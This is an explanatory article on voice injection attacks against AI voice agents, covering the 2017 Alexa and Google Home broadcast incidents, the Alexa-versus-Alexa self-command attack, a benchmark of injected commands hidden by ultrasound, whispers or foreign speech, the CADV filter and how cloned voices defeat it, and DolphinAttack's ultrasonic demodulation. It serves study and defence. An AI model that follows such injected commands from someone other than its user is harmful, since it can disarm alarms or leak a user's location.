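# Voice injection: how sound, hidden commands and cloned voices can misdirect AI voice agents

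## How a voice agent hears speech and decides to act

Voice injection means misdirecting an AI voice agent through what it hears. A voice agent takes spoken requests and can act on them by calling software tools, so a spoken sentence can lead to a grocery order, an email or an unlocked door. An attacker can play a command near the device, hide an instruction in a recording the agent will process, get an instruction into a transcript, or copy the user's voice. Researchers showed some of these attacks on earlier voice assistants. Agents now keep information between conversations, plan tasks with several steps and operate other software, so a sentence attributed to the wrong person can do more damage than before.

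### From microphone to tool call

A small detector on a smart speaker continuously checks incoming sound for a wake word, the name or phrase that opens a session. The device passes sound to larger models only after a match. Because wake words are tiresome to repeat, some systems accept follow-up requests without one. These systems need another way to tell a request from talk between people in the room, a task engineers call device-directed speech detection. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), a paper on this task, credits Mallidi and colleagues with its modern form, a classifier that combines the sound itself with features from the speech recogniser, the component that turns sound into text. Their system had an equal error rate of 5.2 per cent on devices listening from across a room. At the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent, it accepted about one in twenty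 utterances addressed to somebody else and ignored about one in twenty addressed to it. That may be good enough for convenience, but it is weak security, because a television produces hundreds of utterances in an evening and some speakers may be trying to fool the system.

Once a session is open, the agent has to detect where a request starts and stops. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two methods. The default starts a turn when sound exceeds an adjustable threshold and ends it after a set period of silence, which is half a second in the sample configuration. The alternative uses a classifier to estimate, from the words so far, how likely it is that the user has finished. Neither method checks who is talking, so a loud enough radio can open a turn as easily as the owner can.

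The speech recogniser then turns the sound into words, and a language model interprets the request. If the request requires an action, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to act. Here the call might name an ordering function and give the product and quantity. The surrounding application then runs or rejects the call.

In practice these steps overlap. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the moment when the speaker finishes from the moment of commitment, when the system lets its interpretation govern stored data or an action. An agent may start reasoning before the speaker has finished, provided that it can still discard the result. It may also wait after the speech has ended while it works out who was talking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take sound directly. The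 rate of tool calls made before the user had stopped speaking ranged from 10.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime to 41.6 per cent for Grok. The tools were mock-ups, so no purchase or cancellation took place. But a real agent that behaved this way could place an order before the television finished a sentence whose ending might have shown that nobody was talking to the agent.

### Two ways to connect sound to a language model

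Voice agents have two main designs. The older one, called a cascade, puts a separate speech recogniser in front of a text model. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), with one model transcribing the speech, another composing a reply and a third reading it out. In the newer design, an audio-language model takes in the sound directly, without a separate transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. Some models convert the sound into discrete audio tokens, which join the text tokens in the model's input. Others compute continuous numerical features and project them into the space in which the model represents text. A hybrid scheme combines the two.

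Direct models tend to be quicker than cascades, and the best of them cope better with messy speech. Lin and colleagues tested five direct models and a cascade, built from the recogniser Whisper and the language model GPT-4o, on 100 recordings by 12 speakers. The recordings were full of hesitations and corrections. GPT-Realtime made exactly the right tool calls in 60 per cent of the tasks and took 6.9 seconds to answer, while the cascade managed 45 per cent and took 10.1 seconds. When speakers changed their minds in mid-sentence, GPT-Realtime scored 59 per cent and the cascade 18. But two of the direct models, Grok and Ultravox, scored below the cascade overall.

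Newer models have since replaced several of those in the test. OpenAI reported in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the fastest model in the test, as a legacy preview and recommends Gemini 3.8 Live instead.

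How much each design keeps about who spoke and from where matters more for security. A transcript keeps the words but loses the pitch, accent, loudness and room echo, and often any sign that two people were speaking at once. If the owner, a visiting child and a television each say "order more", the text model receives the same two words each time. A developer can restore some of this information with diarisation, software that labels stretches of sound by speaker, but each component must then pass the labels on to the next. An audio-language model receives the voice itself, including indirect clues to distance such as loudness and echo. Xu and colleagues caution that keeping acoustic information does not guarantee that it will be used correctly later.

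An advantage of the cascade is that other software can read its transcript. In its developer guide *Voice agents*, OpenAI recommends this design to those who want to inspect the text or run policy checks before the agent responds. A direct model can act without producing such text. Xu and colleagues describe less visible decision-making as the drawback of integration, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools.

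OpenAI's current system, GPT-Live, mixes the designs. It is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that its audio path has no separate turn detector. Some other parts of ChatGPT, including parts of its safety infrastructure, still need discrete turns, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing and labels each one as the user's or the assistant's. Because there are only two labels, any television speech that gets transcribed would presumably be labelled as the user's.

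GPT-Live sends reasoning and tool use to a second model, which can be a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. In one configuration, the developer's application writes the request to that model using transcript fragments, which OpenAI describes as text with start and end times and warns may contain mistakes. The second model then picks the tool without receiving the audio, so any evidence in the sound about who was speaking is lost, as it would be in a cascade, unless it reaches that model some other way. OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the application.

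### Why sound is hard to secure

A keyboard takes input from whoever is sitting at it, while a microphone takes input from everyone in range. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, call audio interfaces passive, omnidirectional sensors and build their account of the threat on that fact. They treat the user's voice as the only thing the agent should trust and all the surrounding sound as untrusted. Yet the two arrive mixed together. If b(t) is the user's speech at time t and m(t) is the attacker's sound, the agent receives

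y(t) = b(t) + m(t)

and has to infer from the sum alone which part deserved its trust. A chat program is better placed, because it knows which account sent each message.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of input, with no firm boundary between them. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting an instruction into the material, such as a web page the user wants summarised, so that the model follows it. Audio prompt injection puts the instruction into sound that an agent processes, so that the agent follows someone other than its user.

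Chen and colleagues consider audio-language models especially exposed because their audio input can be material to analyse, an instruction to follow, or both at once. For example, if a user asks for a transcript of a meeting in which a colleague says "send the minutes to everyone", the agent should just write the sentence down. If the user says the same sentence to the agent, it is an instruction. The agent therefore needs more than the words themselves to tell the two cases apart.

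Some products let the model judge which sounds call for a reply. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a feature called proactive audio, which keeps Gemini silent during background chatter. In its example, a developer has told the model to join in only when the conversation turns to Italian cooking. Gemini stays silent while two people chat about food in general, then answers when one of them asks about pizza. Triggering replies by topic is reasonable for a cooking companion, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can also choose the topic.

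### Speaker, addressee and permission

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, an October survey of security risks in such agents, put the problem in a compact form. Let x be the sound that the agent picks up, c the context (the earlier conversation, for example) and u the requested operation. A function G infers who spoke, s, and whom they were addressing, d. A permission rule P then returns 1 if the operation may go ahead for that speaker and addressee in that context, and 0 if it may not. With a hat on the values that the system infers and a star on the true ones:

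(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

a* = P(s*, d*, u, c)

A security failure occurs when â = 1 and a* = 0, meaning the inferred values permit an action that the true values would forbid. The opposite error, â = 0 and a* = 1, is the refusal of a legitimate request. Defences have to account for both errors, since a rule that refuses every request would prevent all security failures but make the agent useless.

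In the kitchen example, suppose the owner has just asked how many coffee filters are left, and the household's rule is that any adult who lives there may order groceries by speaking to the device. A character in a television drama then tells another character to "order more". The context supplies the missing noun, so u becomes an order for coffee filters. The true speaker is an actor in a broadcast and the true addressee is another character, so a* = 0. If G attributes the words to the owner and takes the agent to be the addressee, then ŝ and d̂ are both wrong, â = 1, and the order goes through. A correct value for either ŝ or d̂ would have prevented the order. An advertisement that deliberately addresses the device is a harder case, because d̂ is correct and only a correct ŝ can prevent the order.

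The same goes for voice cloning, which uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. Someone who plays a clone of the owner's voice is addressing the agent, so d̂ = d*, but ŝ is wrong because it identifies the source as the owner instead of the impersonator. A better test of whether speech is addressed to the device would have caught the television drama, but it would not catch the clone. A check on the speaker's voice might also catch the drama, but the clone is designed to pass that check.

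The agent cannot decide whether to act from ŝ alone, even when ŝ is correct. A device may recognise a child's voice perfectly, but the child may still have no permission to spend money. The survey therefore separates the inference G from the rule P.

The formula also takes P as given. If the household lets any voice in the room order groceries, P returns 1 for the advertisement even with the true values filled in, so the order doesn't count as a failure under this definition. The formula also uses the same u on both lines. An adversarial perturbation (a small change to a recording, computed to alter a model's output while people notice little or nothing) can lead the agent to an operation that nobody audibly requested. This counts as a failure under the formula only if the maker of the perturbation is treated as the true speaker.

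### Who the attacker is, and what counts as success

Many attackers are third parties whose sound reaches the agent: a broadcaster, a bystander, or the maker of a video that the user wants summarised. In the setting Chen and colleagues study, such an attacker can alter the audio but cannot see or choose what the user says or types, and must avoid alerting a user who is present. An impersonator uses a cloned or recorded copy of the user's voice to pass as the user.

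In audio jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who controls the entire input and tries to get output that the developer has forbidden. The agent correctly identifies who is speaking and to whom, so jailbreaking falls outside voice injection. The two also need different defences, because training a model to refuse harmful content helps little against injected requests, which can look harmless. For example, sending an email breaks no content policy, even when the email carries the user's private data to a stranger.

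Published safety tests do not always cover both problems. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports scores for disallowed content. OpenAI's testers also tried impersonation, speaker identification and audio perturbations, but the card does not report how often sound from someone other than the user can trigger a tool call.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on which trials are chosen and what counts as success. Chen and colleagues report average rates of 79 to 96 per cent on 13 audio-language models, for six kinds of misbehaviour ranging from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. Their attacks assume access to the model's architecture and parameters. Liu and colleagues report an average of 69.1 per cent against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google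 has since followed with newer models. Their attacker had no access to the model's internals and had to compete with the user's own speech.

The two results come from set-ups too different for their percentages to be meaningfully compared. Liu and colleagues judged success from the tool calls recorded in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and they caution that this does not prove that every real deployment would carry out the same action. More generally, as Xu and colleagues point out, choosing a tool, running it and bringing about the intended change are separate events, so an attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next.

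Low success rates also need careful interpretation, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). At the same rate, a single airing of an advertisement that reached a million devices would set off about 50,000 of them.

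## Audible commands from broadcasts, bystanders and background speech

The simplest way to misdirect a voice agent is to speak a command near it. A television station did this by accident in January 2017, and an advertiser did it deliberately three months later.

### Two broadcasts in 2017

On 5 January 2017, XETV, a San Diego station, ran a story about a six-year-old girl in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Amazon Echo. The anchor, Jim Patton, remarked that he loved the little girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". Viewers then complained that their own devices had tried to order a dollhouse, according to ABC7 Chicago's *News report on accidental Amazon Alexa order sets off viewer devices* (2017). Patton's sentence contained the wake word and a product name, though he was not making a request or talking to a device.

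There is only thin evidence for the wave of unwanted dollhouses described in later retellings. Fortune (2017) repeated the station's estimate that "a handful" of people had reported the problem. Snopes (2017) looked for completed orders, found none, and noted that Alexa asked for a spoken "yes" before buying anything. A source told Adweek that there had been no influx of dollhouse orders. The broadcast probably woke some Echos and may have started some orders, but there is no good evidence that any were completed. Amazon relied on existing controls. Gizmodo reported that voice ordering was on by default, and Amazon pointed out that owners could turn it off.

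Burger King designed its advertisement of 12 April 2017 to trigger voice assistants. At the end of the 15-second spot, an actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked what the Whopper was. Phones and smart speakers around the country read out the ingredients from Wikipedia, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. Google had no part in the advertisement and blocked it within three hours by changing its servers, according to International Business Times' *Burger King Whopper ad*. After that, the recording still woke a Google Home but got no answer, while a person in the room who asked the same question did.

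Google probably blocked the advertisement by matching its sound, according to a Verge report cited in PYMNTS's *Google Home Activated By Burger King Ad*. Blocking a known recording is quick and barely affects ordinary users, since nobody's own voice will match the clip. But it works only once the company knows about the recording. A new take by the same actor would need a new entry on the block list, and a sound played once to a single household would never get one.

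The advertisement did little harm because the request only made the device read something out. But pranksters edited the Wikipedia article before the block took effect, so the answer, like the question, came from strangers, and some speakers listed toenail clippings and rat among the ingredients.

### An Echo that acted on its own loudspeaker

Commands from a television can reach a device only if the television is switched on and in the same room. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an attacker can avoid this requirement by making an Echo play the commands itself. The Echo's microphones picked up the sound from its own loudspeaker, a few centimetres away, and the device responded to the wake word as it would in any other speech. An attacker could play the commands by pairing a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth or by persuading the owner to open a malicious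 radio station offered as a "skill", Amazon's name for a third-party voice application.

An Echo normally lowers its playback volume when it detects the wake word, which made longer commands hard to recognise. The researchers found a bug that kept the volume up. When they used it, a third-generation Echo Dot switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, dialled a chosen phone number in 11 of 15 and altered a linked calendar in 8 of 9. It also made an Amazon purchase in all five attempts, but bought the wrong product in one of them.

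Those purchases needed the same spoken "yes" that had protected the San Diego viewers, and the attackers included it in their recording. Asking for confirmation helps prevent accidental purchases because a newsreader does not wait for Alexa's question and answer it. It does little to stop an attacker who has planned for the question and can reach the same microphone.

The attack's main weakness was that people could hear the commands. In tests in three households, everyone in the same room noticed them, but nobody in non-adjacent rooms did. Esposito and colleagues also tried using adversarial perturbation to disguise commands as music, but at most 2 per cent of those samples produced a complete command. An attacker would therefore do better to wait until the owner was out or asleep. Pairing took about 25 seconds inside the house. The researchers could then reconnect from outside all three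 homes, in two cases through two walls. John Bambenek, a security specialist quoted by Threatpost, thought that people living with domestic violence were most at risk because their attacker has already been indoors.

The study included a malicious skill that impersonated Alexa. A skill normally closes after eight seconds without a reply, but this one stayed open for more than an hour by inserting long silences into its answers. It captured all 41 requests that members of the three households made to it. They noticed that the replies were slow but attributed this to a bug. Only one of them restarted the device.

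Amazon received the findings in January 2021 and rated them medium severity. In March 2022 it told Threatpost that it had fixed the self-waking problem caused by long silences in skills. The Tom's Guide article *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* reported that the patches also stopped radio stations from delivering commands. Amazon's statement does not mention attacks that streamed audio over Bluetooth, which worked without a skill in the researchers' tests.

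Self-issued commands should be the easiest to stop, because the device has a copy of everything it plays. Esposito and colleagues suggest scanning that outgoing sound for the wake word and ignoring it when the microphone picks it up. But an Echo has no copy of the television's sound, so this would not have helped in San Diego.

### Commands spoken over the user

In all these cases, little other sound competed with the unwanted command. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the command overlaps with the user's speech during a session the user has already opened. The attacker needs no wake word, but for the attack to work, the model has to pick the command out of the mixed audio and follow it instead of what the user is saying.

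The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark starts from 200 pairs of written instructions. Each pair joins an ordinary request to a harmful one in one of eight settings: the smart home, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system control. In one smart-home pair, the user wants the air conditioning turned up and the attacker wants the burglar alarm off. The researchers used a speech generator to voice the two instructions separately, then mixed them. They also favoured the attacker by boosting the injected speech, compressing it to fit inside the user's turn and opening it with a phrase that imitated a system status message. The attack's average success rate ranged from about 20 to 61 per cent, depending on the phrase.

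The researchers then disguised the injected speech by one of ten methods. Two try to make the speech inaudible by using very high frequencies or ultrasound. Five produce sounds that people can hear but struggle to understand, such as pulses, whispering or speech with a scrambled spectrum. The other three use intelligible speech that the user may not follow because it is in a foreign language, in a dialect or at an altered speed.

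Eleven models received the mixtures in a sandbox with more than 50 mock tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped label the results by comparing each model's tool calls with the calls that model made without interference. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge has its own biases.

The attacker's instruction succeeded in 49.37 per cent of trials on average. Success rates varied more by attack method than by model. Speech labelled as ultrasonic succeeded in 81.55 per cent of trials, pulses in 75.50, foreign-language speech in 72.36 and whispers in 5.77. The foreign-language result is perhaps the most worrying, because the attacker does not have to manipulate the signal, only to use a language that the model understands and the user does not.

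Even a failed attack could stop the models from carrying out the user's request. They did what the user wanted in 75.95 per cent of trials without interference, but in only 22.55 per cent when whispered commands played under the user's voice. In at least 70 per cent of the whisper trials, then, neither the user nor the attacker got what they asked for. Because the undisturbed trials had no competing sound, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a rival instruction from the effect of noise over the user's voice.

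### Whether better models are easier to hijack

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate, 26.95 per cent, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, 69.10 per cent. Liu and colleagues see a "capability paradox" here, in which a model that understands speech better also understands the attacker better. Their figures for undisturbed requests partly support this. Flash-Lite carried out only 42 per cent of them, against 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that fails to carry out most of its owner's clear requests will also fail to carry out many of an attacker's, so its low attack success rate is not evidence of security.

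The table below compares the two abilities. The last column divides attack success by the score on undisturbed requests to roughly correct for competence.

| Model | User's request done, no attack (%) | User's request done, under attack (%) | Attack success (%) | Attack success ÷ no-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 93.0 | 41.0 | 69.1 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 36.8 | 59.7 | 0.73 |
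| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5 | 26.4 | 56.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0 | 26.3 | 55.6 | 0.68 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5 | 20.2 | 53.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 23.2 | 50.5 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o Audio (preview) | 83.0 | 29.3 | 49.6 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 0.48 |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5 | 12.7 | 44.3 | 0.67 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5 | 16.9 | 32.9 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0 | 10.1 | 27.0 | 0.64 |

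Across the eleven models, the correlation between competence and attack success is about 0.79, but much of that comes from the two extremes, Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. Without them, the correlation drops to about 0.51, which is weak evidence from only nine models.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the clearest exception. It followed undisturbed requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro did, yet attacks on it succeeded 24 percentage points less often. After the correction, it is the most resistant model in the test, and Flash-Lite ranks in the middle. The correction is crude, because the harmful instructions may have been easier or harder to carry out than the ordinary ones. Still, the "paradox" seems to be a tendency rather than a rule. A model has to understand an injected command to follow it, but it can understand the command and still not act on it. Liu and colleagues do not explain what made Qwen3-Omni-Flash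 different.

Gemini 3 Pro's rates for satisfying the user and satisfying the attacker add up to 110 per cent, so it must have satisfied both in at least a tenth of trials. Such an attack can go unnoticed, because a user whose request succeeded has little reason to check what else the agent did.

The test included neither GPT-Live-1 nor Gemini 3.8 Live, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of products.

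### From sound files to a real room

The 81.55 per cent for ultrasonic commands needs a separate caution because the main benchmark gave the models audio files, without using a microphone. A real ultrasonic attack sends speech on a carrier too high for people to hear and depends on the microphone's hardware to turn it back into ordinary sound. Speech models commonly work with sound sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't contain frequencies above 8,000 hertz. That limit is far below ultrasound, so a true ultrasonic signal would be missing from the recording.

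The models must therefore have received something in the audible range, perhaps speech that had already passed through a real or simulated microphone. Liu and colleagues do not describe this step. The figure is best read as the success rate of an ultrasonic command once the hardware has picked it up. It does not measure how often the hardware would do so.

In their physical tests, with the attacking loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69 per cent when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28 per cent when it stood at a right angle. Success also declined with distance, most of all for the inaudible methods. Foreign-language commands were less affected. They were played to three further models from two, three, four and five metres, and succeeded in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. One model failed at three metres but succeeded at four and five,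 which suggests that chance played a part and that a single result per distance is weak evidence.

An attacker does not have to wait for the user to pause. When the injected speech covered more of the user's sentence, attack success held steady or rose, and the models carried out fewer of the users' own requests. Once the overlap passed three quarters, they often carried out fewer than 20 per cent.

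The researchers also attacked a commercial phone that runs the Doubao assistant. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, asked it about the weather and a travel route, without knowing when or in what form an attack would come. About 60 per cent of the inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's instruction, and few volunteers noticed them. The volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds, and when commands were in dialects or foreign languages, they tended to hear a voice but not understand the command. In a separate demonstration, an injected command made the phone share its live location and send the link to the attacker by text message. The phone tests are better evidence of a practical risk than the sandbox results, although they come from one phone, one fixed request and a small group of young adults with good hearing.

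### Detecting whether speech is addressed to the device

Device-directed speech detection uses a classifier to help a device ignore talk between people in the room. It is the oldest of the defences and was originally meant for convenience. Some newer systems build it into the language model. Wang and colleagues cite SELMA, a single model that detects the wake word, decides whether the speech is meant for the device and transcribes it, so it makes that decision while the audio is still available.

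Such a detector might well have protected the San Diego viewers, since Patton was talking to a colleague and using the past tense. It would have been much less useful against the Burger King ad, because the actor was speaking to the device.

A detector that gives one verdict for each stretch of sound also has trouble when the user and an attacker speak at the same time. It correctly decides that someone is addressing the agent, because the user is, and the attacker's command gets through with the user's request. To avoid this, the system needs to judge each voice separately.

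### Attending to one speaker

One approach is to have the model listen to a particular person and disregard everyone else. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability, SH-Bench. They were concerned about privacy, because a person chatting in a café has not agreed to let a stranger's assistant report the conversation.

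The test set has 200 recordings, each with a main speaker and a bystander. Volunteers recorded half of them from scripts set in places such as gyms, waiting rooms and buses. The researchers assembled the rest from recorded meetings, making the bystander 10 decibels quieter than the main speaker. Each recording has ten multiple-choice questions, five about each person, and "I don't know" is always an option.

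A model answers the questions twice. In general mode it should answer everything correctly. In selective mode it receives a description of the main speaker and an instruction to listen to that person only, so the correct response to a question about the bystander becomes "I don't know". Zhan and colleagues combine the four accuracies, for two speakers in two modes, into a harmonic mean:

SE = 4 / (1/A₁ + 1/A₂ + 1/A₃ + 1/A₄)

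A single low value pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Llama-Omni 2, for example, declined 87 per cent of the questions about bystanders, but its accuracy on the main speaker fell to 32.9 per cent in the same mode, and its overall score was 34.

As with the injected commands, models that understood speech well did not reliably judge whom to listen to. The best model without special training was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer Gemini models have since followed. It scored 75.8 and was nearly perfect on the main speaker. But when told to ignore the bystander, it still gave some answer to about 41 per cent of the questions about that person. Kimi-Audio, which understood bystanders best in general mode, did so for nearly 69 per cent.

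Separating the voices beforehand did not solve the problem. Zhan and colleagues tried a pipeline that isolated the main speaker, transcribed that speech with Whisper and passed the text to GPT-4o. The pipeline declined only 49.1 per cent of the questions about bystanders.

Training helped far more. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 3,768 similar mixtures, pairing each question with one instruction simply to answer and another to refuse if the question concerned the bystander. Correct refusals rose from 31.5 to 96.1 per cent for Step-Audio-2-mini and from 47.6 to 93.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. The gain held when the researchers asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, and when they removed the speaker's description, a change that had lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 14 points.

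However, the tuned models still process the bystander's words. When Zhan and colleagues made the models choose among four answers, without an "I don't know" option, the tuned Qwen model was right 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The tuned Step-Audio model was close to guessing, at 28 per cent.

This is encouraging for defense against voice injection, but the evidence is limited. SH-Bench measures whether a model will reveal what a bystander said, and a model could avoid revealing an overheard sentence but still act on it. The bystanders were also ordinary people talking about their own affairs, with no intent to influence the model. They were quieter than the user in the assembled recordings, whereas Liu and colleagues amplified their injected speech and had it imitate the system. Fine-tuning of this kind may well reduce injection too, but it needs testing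 against commands. It also assumes a single main speaker, which rules out a family giving instructions together.

### Separating the voices and comparing them

Liu and colleagues propose a three-stage filter, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), that processes sound before the agent receives it. It does not need a stored sample of the owner's voice, so it can be used on a shared device or by a guest.

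CADV begins with source separation, using a neural network to estimate a separate track for each sound source in a recording. It presumes that the louder track is the user's voice. If the other track is too faint by comparison, CADV treats it as noise and lets the request through.

Otherwise it compares the speakers. For each track, it computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds, and then measures how similar the two embeddings are. The threshold for treating the voices as the same person varies with the relative loudness of the tracks, because a faint voice gives a less reliable embedding.

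Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the quieter track. This stage exists to discard laughter, interjections and other sounds that could not be an instruction. Let r be the loudness of the quieter track divided by that of the louder one, e₁ and e₂ the two embeddings, δ a fixed loudness threshold and τ(r) the adjustable similarity threshold. CADV blocks the request only when all three conditions hold:

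r > δ, similarity(e₁, e₂) < τ(r), and the transcript contains meaningful speech

Liu and colleagues compared CADV with two defences that add protective text to the model's instructions. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the added text helped somewhat and CADV helped more. This is plausible because a model given a written warning still receives both voices in one stream. The next table gives CADV's results for each method of attack.

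| Method of attack | Success without CADV (%) | Success with CADV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic type | 81.55 | 33.95 |
| Pulse | 75.50 | 25.09 |
| Foreign language | 72.36 | 29.00 |
| High frequency | 70.55 | 2.32 |
| Dialect | 56.18 | 18.82 |
| Noise texture | 48.95 | 6.18 |
| Altered speed | 42.32 | 20.36 |
| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95 | 2.32 |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.59 | 0.68 |
| Whisper | 5.77 | 0.55 |

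The attacks' average success rate falls from 49.4 to 13.9 per cent, but an attacker can choose the most effective method, which still works about a third of the time. Foreign-language commands, which anyone can produce, succeed in 29 per cent of trials.

The filter also blocks legitimate requests. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with recorded background noise from each of six places. CADV wrongly blocked none of them in a station, 0.5 per cent in street traffic, 1 per cent on a bus and 1.5 per cent in a park. It blocked 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a small meeting room where several people were talking. Much of this happens because the last stage checks whether the other voice is saying something meaningful, and a colleague discussing the budget is.

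When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the filter seldom makes mistakes. Suppose that one request in a thousand has an injected command underneath it, that the filter catches 96 per cent of these (the best detection rate in the study) and that it wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 96 attacks and 999 legitimate requests. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, so users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

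Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm a suspicious request instead of refusing it, which would make false alarms less disruptive. But the Echo experiments showed that an attacker may be able to answer the question too, so the user would have to reply through something other than the same open microphone.

CADV has a more basic limit because it compares voices only with each other. It can detect that two people are talking but can't identify which of them is the owner, and it has nothing to compare when only one voice is present. The Burger King advertisement would therefore have passed in a living room where nobody else was speaking, as would a command that an Echo played to itself in an empty house.

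A cloned voice defeats the comparison even when the user is speaking. If the attacker generates the injected command in a copy of the user's voice, separation may still produce two clean tracks, and the transcript may plainly contain an instruction. But the similarity between the embeddings stays above the threshold, so the middle condition fails. Because CADV blocks only when all three conditions hold, the command goes through. A replayed recording of the user has the same effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and leave them for future work. In their benchmark, the speech generator used separate voice profiles for the user and the attacker, so the results in the table cover only attackers who did not imitate the user's voice.

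## Commands carried by ultrasound and light

Microphones can recover speech from ultrasound because of a small flaw in how they respond to sound, which Liu and colleagues did not explain in their benchmark. Light can also produce a false signal in microphones, but through a different mechanism.

### How ultrasound turns back into speech

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz (20 kHz), and many adults hear less. An attacker can move a spoken command above that limit by amplitude modulation, the technique behind AM radio. A steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, grows stronger and weaker in step with the speech. If x(t) is the speech, f the carrier's frequency and m the depth of the modulation, the transmitted sound is

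s(t) = (1 + m·x(t))·cos(2πft)

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to this sound, and a filter behind it would remove everything above the audible range, so nothing of the command would survive. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly non-linear, meaning that twice the sound does not give exactly twice the voltage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model this with a squared term, in which a₁ and a₂ are constants of the hardware:

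output = a₁·s + a₂·s²

Because cos²(2πft) equals (1 + cos(4πft))/2, the squared term becomes

a₂·s² = a₂·(1 + m·x)²·(1 + cos(4πft))/2

The a₁ term stays near the frequency f, and the part multiplied by cos(4πft) lies near 2f. The filter removes both, which leaves

a₂·(1/2 + m·x + m²x²/2)

The constant 1/2 makes no sound, m·x is the original speech, and m²x²/2 is distortion. The filter comes after the microphone, so it removes the ultrasound and passes the recovered command on to the speech recogniser. The microphone recovers the speech only because the attacker also sends a steady carrier, the "1" in the formula for s(t), without which only the x² term would remain.

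If an attacker modulates a 25 kHz carrier with a 400 Hz tone, the transmitted sound contains three inaudible frequencies: 24,600, 25,000 and 25,400 Hz. Squaring produces their sums and differences. The filter removes the sums, which lie near 50,000 Hz. The difference between the carrier and either neighbour is 400 Hz, which reproduces the attacker's tone, but the difference between the two neighbours adds an unwanted tone at 800 Hz. According to the formula, the 800 Hz tone is m/4 times as strong as the 400 Hz tone, or a quarter as strong at full modulation.

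Speech contains many frequencies at once, so its x² term adds their doubles, sums and differences. Because x² is never negative, its average rises and falls with the loudness of the speech, which adds a slow variation below the pitch of a human voice. A detector can look for both traces. An attacker can make them fainter by reducing m, but this also weakens the recovered speech.

Real hardware does not follow the formula exactly. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, they also found a component at 1,200 Hz, which squaring alone cannot produce. With some carriers, the 800 Hz component was stronger than the 400 Hz one. A detector based on the formula might therefore work well on one device and badly on another.

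### DolphinAttack and the problem of range

Zhang and colleagues tried inaudible commands on 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car, running seven speech recognition systems. Nearly all of them responded. The researchers started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system. They counted an attempt as successful only if the device recognised every word.

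The range was short and varied greatly between devices. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, but an iPhone SE managed only 30 cm, the Audi 10 cm and an iPhone 6s 4 cm. All the iPhones ran Siri, so most of the difference between them probably came from their microphones and circuits. Each model also responded to its own range of carrier frequencies, so an attacker would need to study a device of the same model first. Background noise also reduced recognition. An Apple Watch recognised the test command every time in a simulated office, but only 80 per cent of the time in a simulated café and 30 per cent in a simulated street.

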